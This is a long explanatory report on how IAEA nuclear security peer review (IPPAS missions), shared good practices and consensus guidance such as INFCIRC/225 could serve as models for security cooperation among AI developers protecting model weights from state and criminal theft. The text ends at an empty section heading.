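# Nuclear security peer review and best-practice exchange as models for security cooperation among AI developers

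## What nuclear security cooperation is and why it is compared with protecting AI models

Nuclear security means preventing, detecting and responding to theft, sabotage and other malicious acts involving nuclear or other radioactive material and the facilities that hold it. It includes fences, armed guards, background checks on staff, computer defences and plans for finding missing material. Each state handles its own nuclear security under its own laws, but states also cooperate a good deal. They invite foreign specialists to review their protection, write guidance together, train one another's staff and report thefts to a shared database. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), an intergovernmental organisation in Vienna, coordinates much of this cooperation.

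Companies that train the most capable AI models have a related worry about theft. A trained model is a file that foreign intelligence services would like to copy, and its theft could harm people who have nothing to do with the company. For that reason, people often compare protecting models with protecting nuclear material. These comparisons tend to be imprecise, usually starting with how they describe the IAEA.

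### Security and safeguards

The IAEA does two jobs that outsiders confuse. One is safeguards, in which it verifies under legal agreements that governments themselves are not diverting nuclear material to weapons. Inspectors compare a state's accounts of its uranium and plutonium with what they find on site, take samples, and install seals and cameras. If a state breaks its agreement, the agency's board can report it to the United Nations Security Council.

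In nuclear security, the government defends against thieves, saboteurs and disloyal employees. The IAEA has no general right to inspect a state's security measures. According to the IAEA's *Nuclear Security Review 2025*, responsibility for nuclear security within a state "rests entirely with that State", and the agency helps when a government asks. Under its International Physical Protection Advisory Service (IPPAS), for instance, the agency visits by invitation and gives advice. Much of the funding is also voluntary. The agency's Nuclear Security Fund, which depends on donations, had a budget of €28 million in 2024, and the donors that year included China, Pakistan and the United States.

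Participants in nuclear security cooperation help one another improve security, on the assumption that all of them want it to work. Because they do not verify one another's promises, this is a more modest precedent than the safeguards people often mean when they call for "an IAEA for AI". Under such safeguards, inspectors with legal powers would check whether a developer or a government was keeping to an agreement.

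### A treaty without an enforcer

Some nuclear security duties are legally binding on states. The main treaty is the Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material, which states adopted in October 1979 and which entered into force in February 1987. It originally set protection standards mainly for nuclear material in international transport, and it required its parties to make theft of such material a crime. A July 2005 amendment extended the duty of protection to nuclear facilities and to material in domestic use, storage and transport, so the treaty also covered sabotage of a reactor.

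The Amendment could not enter into force until two thirds of the parties had ratified it, which took almost eleven years. Leaders at the Nuclear Security Summits of 2010 to 2016 urged governments to ratify, and it entered into force on 8 May 2016. By December 2024, the IAEA counted 165 parties to the Convention and 137 to the Amendment, so 28 parties were bound only by the Convention's original, narrower duties.

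Neither text has an enforcement mechanism. A party to the amended Convention must have a legal framework, a competent authority and a system of physical protection, and it must apply a list of general principles as far as is reasonable and practicable. No international body checks whether the guards at a given site are effective, and there is no penalty if they are not. The voluntary reviews and shared guidance developed in the absence of such enforcement.

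One of the treaty's principles is that a state should base protection on its own current evaluation of the threat. Many states do this using a design basis threat, an official description of the attackers a protection system must defeat. It might specify the number of attackers, their weapons and tools, and whether an employee is helping them. The operator of a site then designs its barriers and guard force to stop that group. Governments usually keep the description secret because attackers who knew what a site was designed to withstand could plan to exceed it.

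### What thieves have taken

Nuclear and other radioactive material has been stolen, though the best-known figures need careful interpretation. The IAEA's Incident and Trafficking Database, which collects reports of such material outside regulatory control, held 4,626 incidents for 1993 to 2025, including 730 thefts or attempted thefts, according to Nuclear News' *More than half of material thefts reported to IAEA occurred during transport* (2026). Almost 55 per cent of the thefts took place during authorised transport, a share that has risen to nearly 70 per cent in the past decade. Nuclear Engineering International reported that the material was still missing in more than 59 per cent of the roughly 400 thefts in transit.

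Most of the items stolen or lost in these cases were radioactive sources from industry, materials analysis or medicine. According to the Nuclear News account, the devices probably attract thieves because they look valuable, second-hand or as scrap. The IAEA judges that 359 incidents, nearly 8 per cent, were likely connected with trafficking or malicious use, according to Physics Today's *IAEA tracks unauthorized incidents involving radioactive material* (2026). The agency considers 68 per cent probably unconnected with either. Physics Today noted that nobody has determined the intent behind the remaining 24 per cent.

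The count also depends on what governments choose to report. Of the database's 145 participating states, 34 reported anything in 2025. Reports rose from 147 in 2024 to 236 in 2025, but the IAEA attributes the increase to late reporting of older cases. A low count for a given year is therefore weak evidence that few incidents occurred that year. Still, the IAEA describes encouraging information sharing as one of the database's key functions, and the figures exist only because governments were willing to admit to losses.

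### Model weights and who would steal them

An AI developer most needs to guard its model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who copies them can run the model. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report from the American research organisation RAND, attributes their appeal to thieves to the expensive computing power, data and research needed to produce them. A study it cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both 2023 models. A thief avoids these costs and pays only to run the finished model, which was estimated to cost half a cent or less per thousand tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write.

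To run a stolen model, the thief needs only computing power and the model's architecture, the structure the weights fit into, which the thief may be able to infer from the weights themselves. The developer's monitoring and usage restrictions do not carry over to the stolen copy. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a later RAND study (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), contends that a weight file gives its new owner a working capability at once, whereas stolen know-how, such as a training recipe, is useful only to an organisation with the chips, data and engineers to carry it out.

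The files run to terabytes, which helps the defender a little, because sending that much data over a slow connection takes time and may attract notice. However, AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* (2025) points out that copying them would be trivial for someone with unthrottled access. Unlike a stolen container of uranium, which leaves a gap on the shelf and which police can seize and return, a copied file leaves the original in place and can be copied again with almost no effort. A developer that discovers the theft cannot tell how many copies exist or switch them off. RAND counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its day leaked irreversibly; the press reports it cited concern models from Meta and the French company Mistral.

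Theft of weights differs from distillation, in which a company trains its own model on the outputs of another company's model. Townsend (2026) reported in *US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities* that three US security agencies had accused Chinese companies of distilling American models. Distillation can transfer much of a model's ability without access to the weights, so better server security does little to stop it.

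States come first on most lists of who would steal the file itself. IANS's *US AI firms face growing spy threat* (2026), a summary of a New York Times investigation, names China, Russia, Persian Gulf states and corporate competitors as sources of the threat to American technology companies. The US government has disbanded a strike force it set up against technology theft. In July 2026, former officials told the House Intelligence Committee that US agencies had not kept pace with China's efforts, as DiMolfetta reported in *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress* (2026).

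AI developers are hiring as though they expect state espionage. Constantin (2026), in *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*, relayed a Financial Times report that OpenAI had hired from the CIA and that Anthropic had recruited from US intelligence for roles monitoring its own staff. In a filing before its stock market listing, Anthropic told investors that it had been "targeted by individuals seeking employment under false identities". According to Ma's *The hottest job in AI right now may be counterintelligence* (2026), Anthropic made 33 counterintelligence hires in 2026 up to mid-November, compared with 14 in 2025 and nine in 2024. Hiring figures are stronger evidence of what companies fear than of what spies have stolen.

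Ordinary criminals can also steal from AI companies without the resources of a state. In October 2026, criminals twice broke into Fireworks, a company that supplies AI infrastructure to other businesses. Greig (2026) reports in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* that the second time, the attackers got in through an outside cloud provider and stole billing records, datasets and other AI-related data.

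### Five security levels

Potential thieves of AI models range from hobbyists to intelligence services, so a claim that a model is secure should specify which attackers it is secure against. RAND proposed five security levels, SL1 to SL5. Each corresponds to a class of attacker, with rough upper limits on the people, time and money behind a single operation.

| Level | Attacker the system should stop | People and time | Budget for the operation |
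|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person with some expertise, several days | Up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for an easy opportunity | One capable person, several weeks | Up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months | Up to $1 million |
| SL4 | Leading state-backed groups on routine operations | 100 people from several trades, a year | Up to $10 million |
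| SL5 | The most capable states on their top priorities | 1,000 people, years | Up to $1 billion |

Insiders fit awkwardly into SL3. A disgruntled researcher has far less than a million dollars but starts with access that an outside gang would have to gain. RAND grouped the two because defending against either takes a comparable investment. RAND also words its claims more weakly at the higher levels. An SL1 system "can likely thwart" its attackers, while an SL5 system "could plausibly be claimed" to stop most of them.

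To build the scale, the researchers interviewed 32 experts, including government security specialists and senior staff at AI developers, and listed 38 methods of attack. They estimated how feasible each method was for each class of attacker, then assigned defences against it to the level at which it becomes a realistic danger. At SL2, weights are stored only on servers, not on laptops. At SL3, authorised staff can access them only through software that makes copying difficult, and an elite outside team tests the defences by trying to break in.

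Like a design basis threat, RAND's approach defines the attacker first and then sets defences to match. But RAND published its descriptions of attackers and let each organisation choose its security level. It described the levels as benchmarks, not as a complete standard or a compliance regime.

It is hard to tell from outside how far up the scale developers are. In *Security*, an undated talk for the research organisation FAR.AI, Lisa Thiergart offered a personal estimate that most leading developers were somewhere between finishing SL2 and solidly reaching SL3, with a few perhaps starting on parts of SL4. There is more agreement about the top of the scale. RAND judged in 2024 that nobody could yet protect an internet-connected model against the most capable attackers, and that the necessary measures might take around five years to develop. Sella Nevo, the study's lead author, wrote in a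 2025 essay for the Institute for Progress, a think tank, that no existing facility could both make full use of a leading model and defend it against such attackers.

### Learning from rivals

A security team at an AI developer struggles to judge its defences against a state, because the relevant attacks rarely come to light. Many of the national security experts who spoke to RAND said that the vast majority of the highly resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. The interviewees agreed fairly well about what weaker attackers can do, but much less about stronger ones. Even some senior security specialists were unaware of certain tools or believed them infeasible. Each developer therefore sees only part of the threat, and what other developers have seen is among the most useful information it could get.

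RAND accepted that AI developers hold information about their threats and defences that they cannot "effectively or responsibly communicate externally". But it considered a purely internal process unsatisfactory, because one team's idiosyncratic view could have consequences far beyond the company. In an essay for the Institute for Progress, Nevo argued that companies also have economic incentives to underinvest in security. A company bears only a fraction of the harm from a compromise. For example, if a foreign state plants a hidden weakness for use in wartime, the company's peacetime profits do not suffer. A company that spends heavily on security while its competitors do not will also fall behind them.

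The people best able to review one AI developer's defences work for its competitors, who are among the suspected thieves. Exchanging experience also carries some risk. At the workshop that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues held on protecting AI know-how, the experts ranked human sources as the highest-priority threat. These include employees who let information slip in casual conversation or at conferences, which is where practitioners swap experience.

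The AI developers that most need to learn from each other also have the most reason to hide how they defend themselves. States with nuclear material face much the same problem, since they are rivals and keep their design basis threats secret, yet they cooperate to some extent. There are three main views on whether AI developers could do the same. Some people would have developers adopt the nuclear arrangements more or less as they are, with voluntary peer review and shared guidance. Others think voluntary arrangements are too weak given the stakes and want binding rules with outside audits. A third group doubts both approaches and would restrict the sharing of security practices, because what developers tell each other may reach an attacker.

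## How an IPPAS mission works

An IPPAS mission is a peer review of a country's nuclear security by specialists whom the IAEA selects from other countries. They spend about two weeks reading documents, interviewing officials and visiting sites, and then give the host government a confidential report with their advice. The IAEA set up the service in 1995 and ran the first missions a year later. The teams follow the IAEA's *International Physical Protection Advisory Service (IPPAS) Guidelines* (2014), which replaced a 1999 edition. This manual is mainly for the reviewers, but a government considering hosting a mission can use it to see what they will ask.

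The United States hosted a mission in February and March 2024 that included a visit to a reactor facility at Sandia National Laboratories in New Mexico, which helps design and maintain American nuclear weapons. The public accounts come from the IAEA and the American hosts, who all had reason to present the mission as a success, but the accounts are detailed enough to compare with the manual.

### Request and preparation

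A government considering a mission can ask the IAEA for a meeting or a workshop. If it decides to go ahead, an official sends a formal request to the IAEA's Division of Nuclear Security and names a contact person. The host and the IAEA agree on the scope.

The IAEA then appoints a staff member as technical officer to organise the mission. With the host's consent, it also picks a team leader, an experienced specialist from a member state. About three to four months before the mission, the two travel to the host country for a preparatory meeting with the regulator and the facilities concerned. There they settle which subjects the team will cover, which sites it will visit, whom it will interview and how it will handle its notes.

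At least a month before the mission, the host supplies background documents in English, such as its nuclear security laws, a summary of each agency's responsibilities, and public descriptions of the sites. It withholds anything sensitive until the team arrives. The IAEA encourages hosts to assess themselves beforehand using the sample questions in the manual, but does not require it.

According to the manual, the whole process takes nine to twelve months from formal request to final report. A diagram in a 2023 IAEA brochure, *International Physical Protection Advisory Service (IPPAS)*, shows three to six months between the request and the preparatory meeting, four to eight more before the mission, and one or two for the final report, for a total of eight to sixteen months.

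The American mission took longer still. The Department of Energy hosted it with the department's National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which oversees Sandia. In her speech at the opening ceremony, *NNSA Administrator Jill Hruby Remarks at International Physical Protection Advisory Service (IPPAS)*, Hruby (2024) said the United States had announced the mission in March 2022, formally requested it that December and chosen the Sandia facility in February 2023. The reviewers arrived a year later and had their final report ready in May 2024, about 17 months after the request.

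Much of that time went into preparation. According to *Sandia participates in voluntary review of nuclear security* (2024), an article in the laboratory's own newspaper, Sandia Lab News, about 70 employees spent roughly a year preparing, working through more than 130 self-assessment items and producing over 160 slides to brief the reviewers. This work may have been worth doing even without a review, since it made people from divisions that seldom work together check their own arrangements. It also meant that the host was very well rehearsed by the time the reviewers arrived.

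### The five modules

The host chooses what the team will review from a set of five modules.

| Module | What the team reviews |
|---|---|
| 1. National regime | Laws, the regulator's powers, licensing, threat assessment, and plans for responding to an attack |
| 2. Nuclear facility | A site's security plan, staff vetting, alarms, barriers, guards and testing |
| 3. Transport | Security plans, responsibilities and protection for material on the move |
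| 4. Radioactive material | Rules, sites and transport for radioactive material such as hospital and industrial sources |
| 5. Computer security | National policy on information and computer security, and its application at sites |

The IAEA recommends that most hosts begin with module 1. A country planning its first nuclear power plant might take only that module, while a country with no nuclear material beyond medical and industrial sources might take modules 4 and 5. A country with reactors and fuel plants could ask for all five, in one mission or several. The 2024 mission to the United States covered the subjects of modules 1 and 2, namely the Department of Energy's rules for nuclear material and how one facility applied them.

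Module 5, on computer security, is the closest to the problem of protecting model weights. The IAEA began developing it in 2011, tried out a computer security review on a mission to the United Kingdom that year, and added the full module in 2012. According to Tafili's *Beyond Physical Protection*, the team starts with national policy and law and then turns to the facility, where it looks at who manages computer security, who has access to which systems, how the site has arranged its networks to resist an intruder, and how it detects and responds to attacks. Twenty-two countries had requested the module by 2023.

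The IAEA has also planned a sixth module, on nuclear material accounting and control. This covers the records and measurements an operator uses to track its material, which help it notice if an employee takes some. The 2023 brochure and the IAEA's *Strengthening Global Nuclear Security Through IPPAS Missions* (May 2025) both described the module as in development. An undated page from ONR, Britain's nuclear regulator, lists only the original five. The sixth module therefore appears to be unfinished.

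### Choosing the reviewers

The IAEA proposes the team, but the host must formally approve the final list and can turn down any individual. Before inviting anyone, the IAEA sends the host a short account of each candidate's expertise and experience. The reviewers are practitioners from member states, with specialities such as nuclear law, guard forces or computer security, and each spends about three weeks on the mission. The IAEA tries to choose people from different national systems so that they can compare the host's methods with several others.

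Once the team is in place, the host is supposed to trust all its members equally and show them the same information. In practice, the host will probably show the team only what it is willing to show the member it trusts least, which gives it a strong reason to use its veto.

The 2024 team had nine members, according to an IAEA press release (2024). Kathleen Heppell-Masys of Atomic Energy of Canada Limited led it. The others were experts from Argentina, Australia, the Czech Republic, Japan, Poland, Switzerland and the United Kingdom, and one IAEA staff member. The United States did not have to accept experts from Russia or China.

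### Two weeks in the host country

A mission usually lasts ten working days. It opens with a meeting at which the host presents its nuclear programme and security arrangements. The reviewers then read documents, interview people, and watch security measures in use, sometimes including exercises.

The IAEA considers the interviews "possibly the most important part" of a mission. Reviewers use them to clear up points in the documents and to confirm or refute what they have observed on site. They are instructed to hold an open discussion rather than an interrogation. Reviewers may add their own questions to the sample ones, which are not a yes-or-no checklist.

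The team meets every working day to compare findings and decide what it still needs to know. Each member writes technical notes on an assigned area, and all the others review them. The team leader's job is to bring the members to a consensus.

The reviewers go through a working draft with the host's officials, partly to correct misunderstandings and partly to "consider the wording from a presentational standpoint". The host must also agree to any photograph or diagram in the report. At an exit meeting, the team leader presents the results and hands over a draft, and the host then has four weeks to comment. The technical officer finishes the report in consultation with the team leader. The host therefore has several chances to soften the language, although the manual gives it no right to remove a finding.

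In the American case, the team did most of its work at the Department of Energy in Maryland, reviewing the legal and regulatory framework. Only four of the nine reviewers travelled to Sandia, which the department had picked from nearly 200 sites. They toured the reactor facility, where scientists run experiments on nuclear chain reactions, and discussed security management and security culture with the staff. They then rejoined their colleagues in Maryland to draft the report, with Sandia employees available to answer questions.

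Accounts differ on how thorough this visit was. The IAEA announced that the team had made "a comprehensive review of physical protection systems" at a nuclear facility. Anita Romero, who helped lead the work at Sandia, told Sandia Lab News that staff had only a short time to show how they protect material, and did so "at a very broad level". Both statements could be true if the reviewers learned mostly from documents and briefings. But Romero had no obvious reason to play down the visit in the laboratory's own newspaper, so it seems safer to assume that the reviewers saw the physical defences only in outline.

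### Recommendations, suggestions and good practices

A mission report gives the host findings rather than a mark or a pass. The IAEA defines the three kinds of findings as follows.

- **Recommendation:** advice on an improvement that the state should make. The team must base it on the Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material and its Amendment, on the security provisions of a code of conduct for radioactive sources, or on the top two tiers of the Nuclear Security Series, the IAEA's guidance publications.
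- **Suggestion:** a proposal for extending an existing programme or a better alternative to a current way of working. The team can base it on the lower tiers of the guidance or on good practice in other countries.
- **Good practice:** an outstanding arrangement that goes beyond the state's obligations and the IAEA's recommendations, and that other states could use as a model.

Recommendations and suggestions differ mostly in the authority behind them. A reviewer who thinks a site needs better alarms can recommend them only by citing a text that states have negotiated. Without such a text, the reviewer can still suggest them based on experience. This distinction keeps reviewers from presenting one country's habits to the host as an international standard. It also means that this kind of peer review depends on agreed guidance to review against.

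The IAEA tells its reviewers that they "can and should be judgmental". But their recommendations have no more legal force than their suggestions. The IAEA strongly encourages the host to act on both, and leaves the decision to the host's own authorities.

After the mission, the host can ask the IAEA for training, help with drafting laws and advice on upgrading the protection of a site. The IAEA also recommends a follow-up mission, ideally after three to five years according to the manual, or three to four according to the 2023 brochure. The follow-up team includes as many of the original reviewers as possible. The team asks whether the host has dealt with each recommendation and suggestion, what it changed, how it evaluated the changes and what difficulties remain.

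A follow-up mission is the closest IPPAS comes to holding a state to account, and it too happens only if the state asks. Britain had its first mission in 2011 and a follow-up in 2016, which looked mainly at what Britain had done about the earlier advice. The United States had its first mission in 2013, at a National Institute of Standards and Technology research reactor. In 2024 it invited a second team, but to a different facility under a different regulator.

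### Who may see what

States worry that a review will expose the weaknesses it is meant to fix, and the IAEA has fairly strict rules to reassure them.

The host decides which sensitive information the reviewers see. The IAEA notes that a team can review more thoroughly if it sees more, but it cannot demand access. Reviewers must protect whatever they learn. They sign the IAEA's confidentiality undertaking, and the host may ask them to sign its own declaration as well.

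The host's rules also govern the reviewers' notes. If the host has no specific rule, the team treats the notes as sensitive and shares them only with people who need to know. At the end of the mission, the team must destroy or return all sensitive material, including electronic files. The technical officer must make sure this happens before the team leaves the country.

The host receives one copy of the final report, and the IAEA keeps the only other copy for any future work with that state. The IAEA classes the report as highly confidential, limits access among its own staff, and gives no part of it to a third party without the host government's express permission. The host may publish the report, and some governments have done so.

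These rules are much better at protecting documents than at preventing reviewers from disclosing what they saw. Reviewers take no notes home, but they remember the site, and the host can rely only on the confidentiality agreements they signed.

Hruby offered the American mission as evidence that the rules are good enough. Other states had often expressed concern about confidentiality, and she told the opening ceremony that admitting foreign experts to a weapons laboratory showed a mission could take place without compromising secret information. The reviewers had only just started work, so she was expressing confidence in the outcome. If they saw the defences only at a broad level, the visit was also a fairly easy test. The mission does show that a state can host a peer review at a very sensitive institution by choosing carefully what to show the reviewers.

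Because of the same rules, outsiders learn very little from a mission. The IAEA normally issues a press release at the end. In 2024 it announced that the United States had a robust nuclear security regime and that the team had made recommendations and suggestions and identified good practices, but it did not reveal what any of them were. In May the head of the IAEA handed over the final report at a conference in Vienna, and NNSA's *International Physical Protection Advisory Service bilateral meeting with IAEA fosters confidence* (2024) repeated the general findings. According to Hruby, the 2013 mission found security in the American civil nuclear industry "robust and sustainable". These statements don't show whether American security improved between the two missions, or what the reviewers thought was wrong with it.

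### What a mission cannot judge

Reviewers compare a state's practices with international texts and with practices elsewhere, and they accept that states can reach the same goal in different ways. According to the manual, a mission is "not a regulatory inspection or an audit against set codes and standards". The reviewers do not certify sites as compliant, and they cannot impose penalties for non-compliance.

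The other, more serious limit is that a team may have neither the time nor the secret information to assess whether a site's protection is effective, as the IAEA warns. Its examples of such information are the design basis threat, how long barriers would delay an intruder, and how long guards would need to respond.

Without these figures, a reviewer cannot do the basic calculation in physical protection, which is whether the armed response will arrive before intruders reach the material. If an alarm goes off when intruders cut through a fence, the remaining barriers hold them for eight minutes, and the response takes ten, it will arrive too late, however good the site's paperwork is. The calculation also depends on the design basis threat, because a door that resists hand tools for eight minutes may resist explosives for only a few seconds.

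So the team mainly checks whether the operator does this calculation properly. It reviews the operator's methods for evaluating its own protection and recommends improvements. It treats the national threat assessment similarly. Reviewers can establish that the state has a systematic process for producing a design basis threat without knowing the details of the threat.

Reviewing the process is still useful. An operator that never tests its guards is unlikely to know whether they would arrive in time, and an experienced visitor can notice the lack of testing without seeing any secret figures. But a favourable report is evidence that a state has sensible laws and procedures, and only weak evidence that a particular site would withstand an attack. If AI developers reviewed each other on the same terms, a team could find out whether a company hires outsiders to try to steal its model weights,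 but might never find out whether they succeeded.

### The Good Practices Database

Most of a mission's findings stay with the host and the IAEA, but with the host's permission the IAEA shares good practices through a database it has kept since 2016. Only contact persons designated by member states can look them up. The IAEA counted 532 entries in 2023, from the 90 missions completed by the end of 2019. According to Tafili, 40 of the entries relate to computer security.

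To mark the hundredth mission, the IAEA published 100 of these entries in its 2023 brochure, after removing sensitive details about the host countries. Some are simple. One operator gave its employees packs of playing cards with a safety or security tip on each card, to encourage them to report problems. Another site limits the spread of malicious software by allowing data in and out of its isolated networks only on dedicated memory sticks.

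Others take more money or more courage. One nuclear power plant has a copy of its digital systems that testers can attack aggressively without endangering the plant. Some operators and regulators hold mock attacks that are deliberately worse than the design basis threat, and they blame no one if the guards lose, so that the guards can learn from it.

An AI developer could adopt several of these ideas right away, and a thief would learn little from any of them, largely because the published entries are so general. A security manager can learn from the list that a plant somewhere has a test copy of its systems, but not how closely the copy matches the original or what the tests found. The contact persons can see the unedited entries, which may be more helpful.

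The database is also limited to what hosts do well. The reviewers' recommendations, which describe what needs fixing, remain in the confidential reports. A state can therefore use the database to find measures worth copying, but not to learn which mistakes other states keep making. The IAEA could identify those mistakes because it has a copy of every report.

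## The IAEA's written guidance and security culture programmes

IPPAS reviewers judge a state's arrangements partly against the Nuclear Security Series, more than 40 IAEA guidance publications issued since 2006. The series is not legally binding, but governments have written parts of it into their own regulations and nuclear export agreements, which can make those parts binding.

Some of the guidance concerns security culture, meaning the shared beliefs, management systems and behaviour that make staff take security seriously. A site with excellent locks is still easy to rob if its employees prop the doors open because they don't believe anyone would attack. The IAEA has published a method organisations can use to check themselves for this kind of weakness.

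### Four tiers

The IAEA divides the series into four tiers, which run from broad principles to technical detail. Security culture comes up in all of them.

| Tier | Purpose | Example: security culture |
|---|---|---|
| Fundamentals | The objective and essential elements of a state's nuclear security | No. 20 (2013) makes a robust security culture part of an essential element |
| Recommendations | Measures that states should take | No. 13 (2011) calls for security culture in every part of physical protection |
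| Implementing Guides | Ways in which states could carry out the recommendations | No. 7 (2008) describes what a security culture consists of |
| Technical Guidance | Details on specific subjects | No. 28-T (2017) gives a method for assessing it |

*Recommendations for the ongoing revision of IAEA NSS No 13* (Lackner, 2025) describes the Fundamentals as a text for high-level decision makers, while regulators are the main users of No. 13. Site managers and security specialists are more likely to need the lower tiers.

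The tiers also let the IAEA update the details without revising the principles. Between January 2011 and August 2024, it issued 29 new publications and seven revisions, according to its *Document Preparation Profile (DPP)* (2024), the plan for revising No. 13. It did not revise No. 13 during that period.

### Drafting by consensus

In these publications, "should" indicates an international consensus that states need to take the recommended measure or an equivalent one, according to an editorial note in the IAEA's *Self-assessment of Nuclear Security Culture in Facilities and Activities*. The IAEA therefore has to establish that such a consensus exists.

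IAEA staff draft each guidance document with experts from member states. The Nuclear Security Guidance Committee, a body of government representatives set up in March 2012, must approve it at three points. The committee first approves an outline and work plan. Later it decides whether a full draft is ready to go to all member states, which then have 120 days to comment. Finally, it approves a version that takes account of their comments.

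The committee grew from 64 to 71 member states in 2024, which the IAEA takes as a sign of growing interest. Fewer countries attend its meetings. The June 2025 meeting drew 74 participants from 49 countries and five international organisations, according to a summary of WNTI's *Chair's report* (2025) on the website of WNTI, a nuclear transport industry body. At that meeting, the committee approved a revision of the guidance on computer security for nuclear control systems to cover AI and cloud computing.

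Consensus makes the guidance harder to dismiss, because governments had 120 days to object to the recommendations that foreign reviewers later cite. But getting every member state to agree is, in Lackner's words, "a complicated proposition". Drafting takes years, and one reluctant state can delay or weaken a change.

### INFCIRC/225

The most influential publication in the series is No. 13, which covers the physical protection of nuclear material and facilities. Its earlier versions predate the series, and specialists still call it INFCIRC/225, after its number among the IAEA's information circulars. A panel of experts wrote the first version in 1972. The IAEA issued a revised text as INFCIRC/225 in 1975, and revised it again in 1977, 1989, 1993 and 1998.

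The 2005 Amendment to the Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material and concern about terrorism prompted work on the current version, Revision 5. The United States led the work, according to an NNSA fact sheet, and the IAEA published Revision 5 in January 2011. It recommends measures against theft and sabotage at facilities and during transport. *IAEA Nuclear Security Recommendations (INFCIRC/225)*, a paper by Matthew Bunn and colleagues, lists several subjects on which Revision 5 made recommendations for the first time, including cyberattacks, insiders and security culture.

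### How non-binding guidance acquires force

Many governments use INFCIRC/225 as the baseline for their own physical protection rules. The IAEA's recommendations are advisory, but operators must comply with them once their national regulator makes them licence conditions. Regulators can also use the series less directly. Britain's ONR, for example, draws on Nos 7, 13 and 20 in its own guidance on security culture.

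States also apply INFCIRC/225 through nuclear trade. According to the IAEA, members of the Nuclear Suppliers Group, an association of states that export nuclear goods, use it to define the "effective physical protection" they require for certain exports. *Developments in the IAEA's Nuclear Security Series and Physical Protection Guidance Document*, a paper from Australia's foreign ministry (DFAT), explains that some bilateral agreements make INFCIRC/225 legally binding for the material supplied under them. The United States also sends officials to foreign sites that hold American-supplied material to check whether the material is protected as INFCIRC/225 recommends.

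This last arrangement is much closer to enforcement than anything in an IPPAS mission. The supplier can insist on a standard and on the right to check it because the buyer wants what it sells. A buyer that would never let IAEA inspectors check its guards and fences may accept visitors from the country that sells it fuel. The arrangement did not require the IAEA to change its guidance or acquire new powers.

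Outside such agreements, states have a lot of freedom in how they apply the text. Many regulators told Lackner that their states follow the "spirit" of INFCIRC/225 and not necessarily every word. She finds this particularly common among advanced nuclear states, whose rules often specify the result an operator must achieve but not how to achieve it. Their systems may well be better than the recommended ones. But a state with a weaker system would also claim to follow the spirit, and an outsider usually cannot tell which kind of system a state has.

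### A revision that takes ten years

The IAEA is now preparing Revision 6. It began reviewing the text in 2019 and held three meetings, with more than 100 participants from over 60 member states, to decide whether the text needed revising. The guidance committee recommended a limited revision in late 2020 and approved the detailed plan in December 2024.

Under that plan, drafting lasts until February 2027, member states comment between July and October 2027, the committee considers the final draft in June 2028, and publication follows in the second quarter of 2029. By then the review will have taken ten years, and Revision 5 will be 18 years old. GRS's *Nuclear Security Recommendations on Physical Protection of Nuclear Material and Nuclear Facilities*, a German tracking page, lists the text as still at the drafting stage, step 5 of the IAEA's process. Drafting meetings took place in Vienna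 in April and May 2025, according to the IAEA's *Nuclear Security Report 2025* (2025).

The changes will be fairly small. The plan keeps the structure and level of detail, and generally limits drafters to adding or editing individual sentences and paragraphs. They are supposed to fix inconsistent definitions and consider new text on subjects such as computer security, insiders, emerging threats and maintaining security during a pandemic.

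One reason for caution is that so many laws and agreements refer to the document, which has made it harder to improve. As Lackner explains, some agreements require the parties to follow all future revisions, while others specify a particular edition. A new edition could therefore change some states' obligations immediately and leave others' unchanged.

Specialists disagree about how far the revision should go. Lackner favours a modest update because she expects states to take longer to adopt more ambitious changes. She thinks states might still be incorporating a very ambitious revision into their national rules when the next revision begins.

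*Modernizing IAEA Recommendations for a Changing Security Landscape* (2026), a paper from the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American non-profit, proposes a much longer list of changes. NTI wants states to set up programmes against insider threats, test their defences with mock attacks based on real threat information, and keep weapons-usable material at as few sites as possible. It also wants the text to mention international advisory missions such as IPPAS, which Revision 5 does not mention.

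NTI has the stronger case on substance, at least about insiders. By its account, insiders took part in nearly every case of nuclear theft or sabotage for which details are available, yet Revision 5 covers them only briefly. Lackner's worry about delay is also reasonable, and the IAEA's plan is much closer to her position.

Lackner and NTI agree that the text should refer to computer security throughout rather than in a separate chapter, which readers might treat as optional. Lackner notes that Revision 5 mentions cyberattack in only two places. She also advises against naming particular technologies unless it is unavoidable, because the new edition has to last at least ten years. AI developers could use a slow consensus text for general duties, but they could hardly wait ten years for practical advice on protecting model weights and would need a quicker way to issue it.

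### Why the guidance can be public

The IAEA publishes the full series online, where anyone can read it, including potential thieves. It can do this because the publications describe what a protection system should achieve and how to design one, but leave out facts about particular sites.

INFCIRC/225 handles the most sensitive subject, the expected attackers, by referring to a document that the public cannot see. For example, one paragraph calls for protection against the attacks from a distance that the state has specified in its own threat assessment or design basis threat. An attacker who reads it learns little more than that a well-run site will have considered such attacks.

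NTI proposes that the Implementing Guides go a little further and name a minimum threat for nuclear power plants and the most sensitive material, including a well-placed insider and "a modest group of well-trained, well-armed outsiders" working in more than one team. This would make it harder for a government to assume, for convenience, that attackers would be weak. NTI gives no number for the group, so a reader couldn't work out how many attackers it would take to overwhelm the guards.

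General guidance has drawbacks for defenders too, because two states can follow the same recommendation and end up with very different levels of protection, depending on the attackers each plans for. NTI accepts some generality in the Recommendations. It wants them to be clear enough for a regulator or peer reviewer to use as a benchmark, with methods and procedures kept in the lower tiers, where the IAEA can update them faster.

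The lower tiers are also public and include a handbook on designing physical protection systems, so the IAEA does not keep all technical detail secret. A handbook can explain how to calculate whether guards will arrive in time without giving the response time at any real plant. A separate guide, No. 23-G, covers protecting sensitive information.

The same distinction would work for some AI security guidance. A public text could recommend that developers restrict which employees can copy model weights, and explain how to test those restrictions, without listing who has access at a given company.

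### What a security culture consists of

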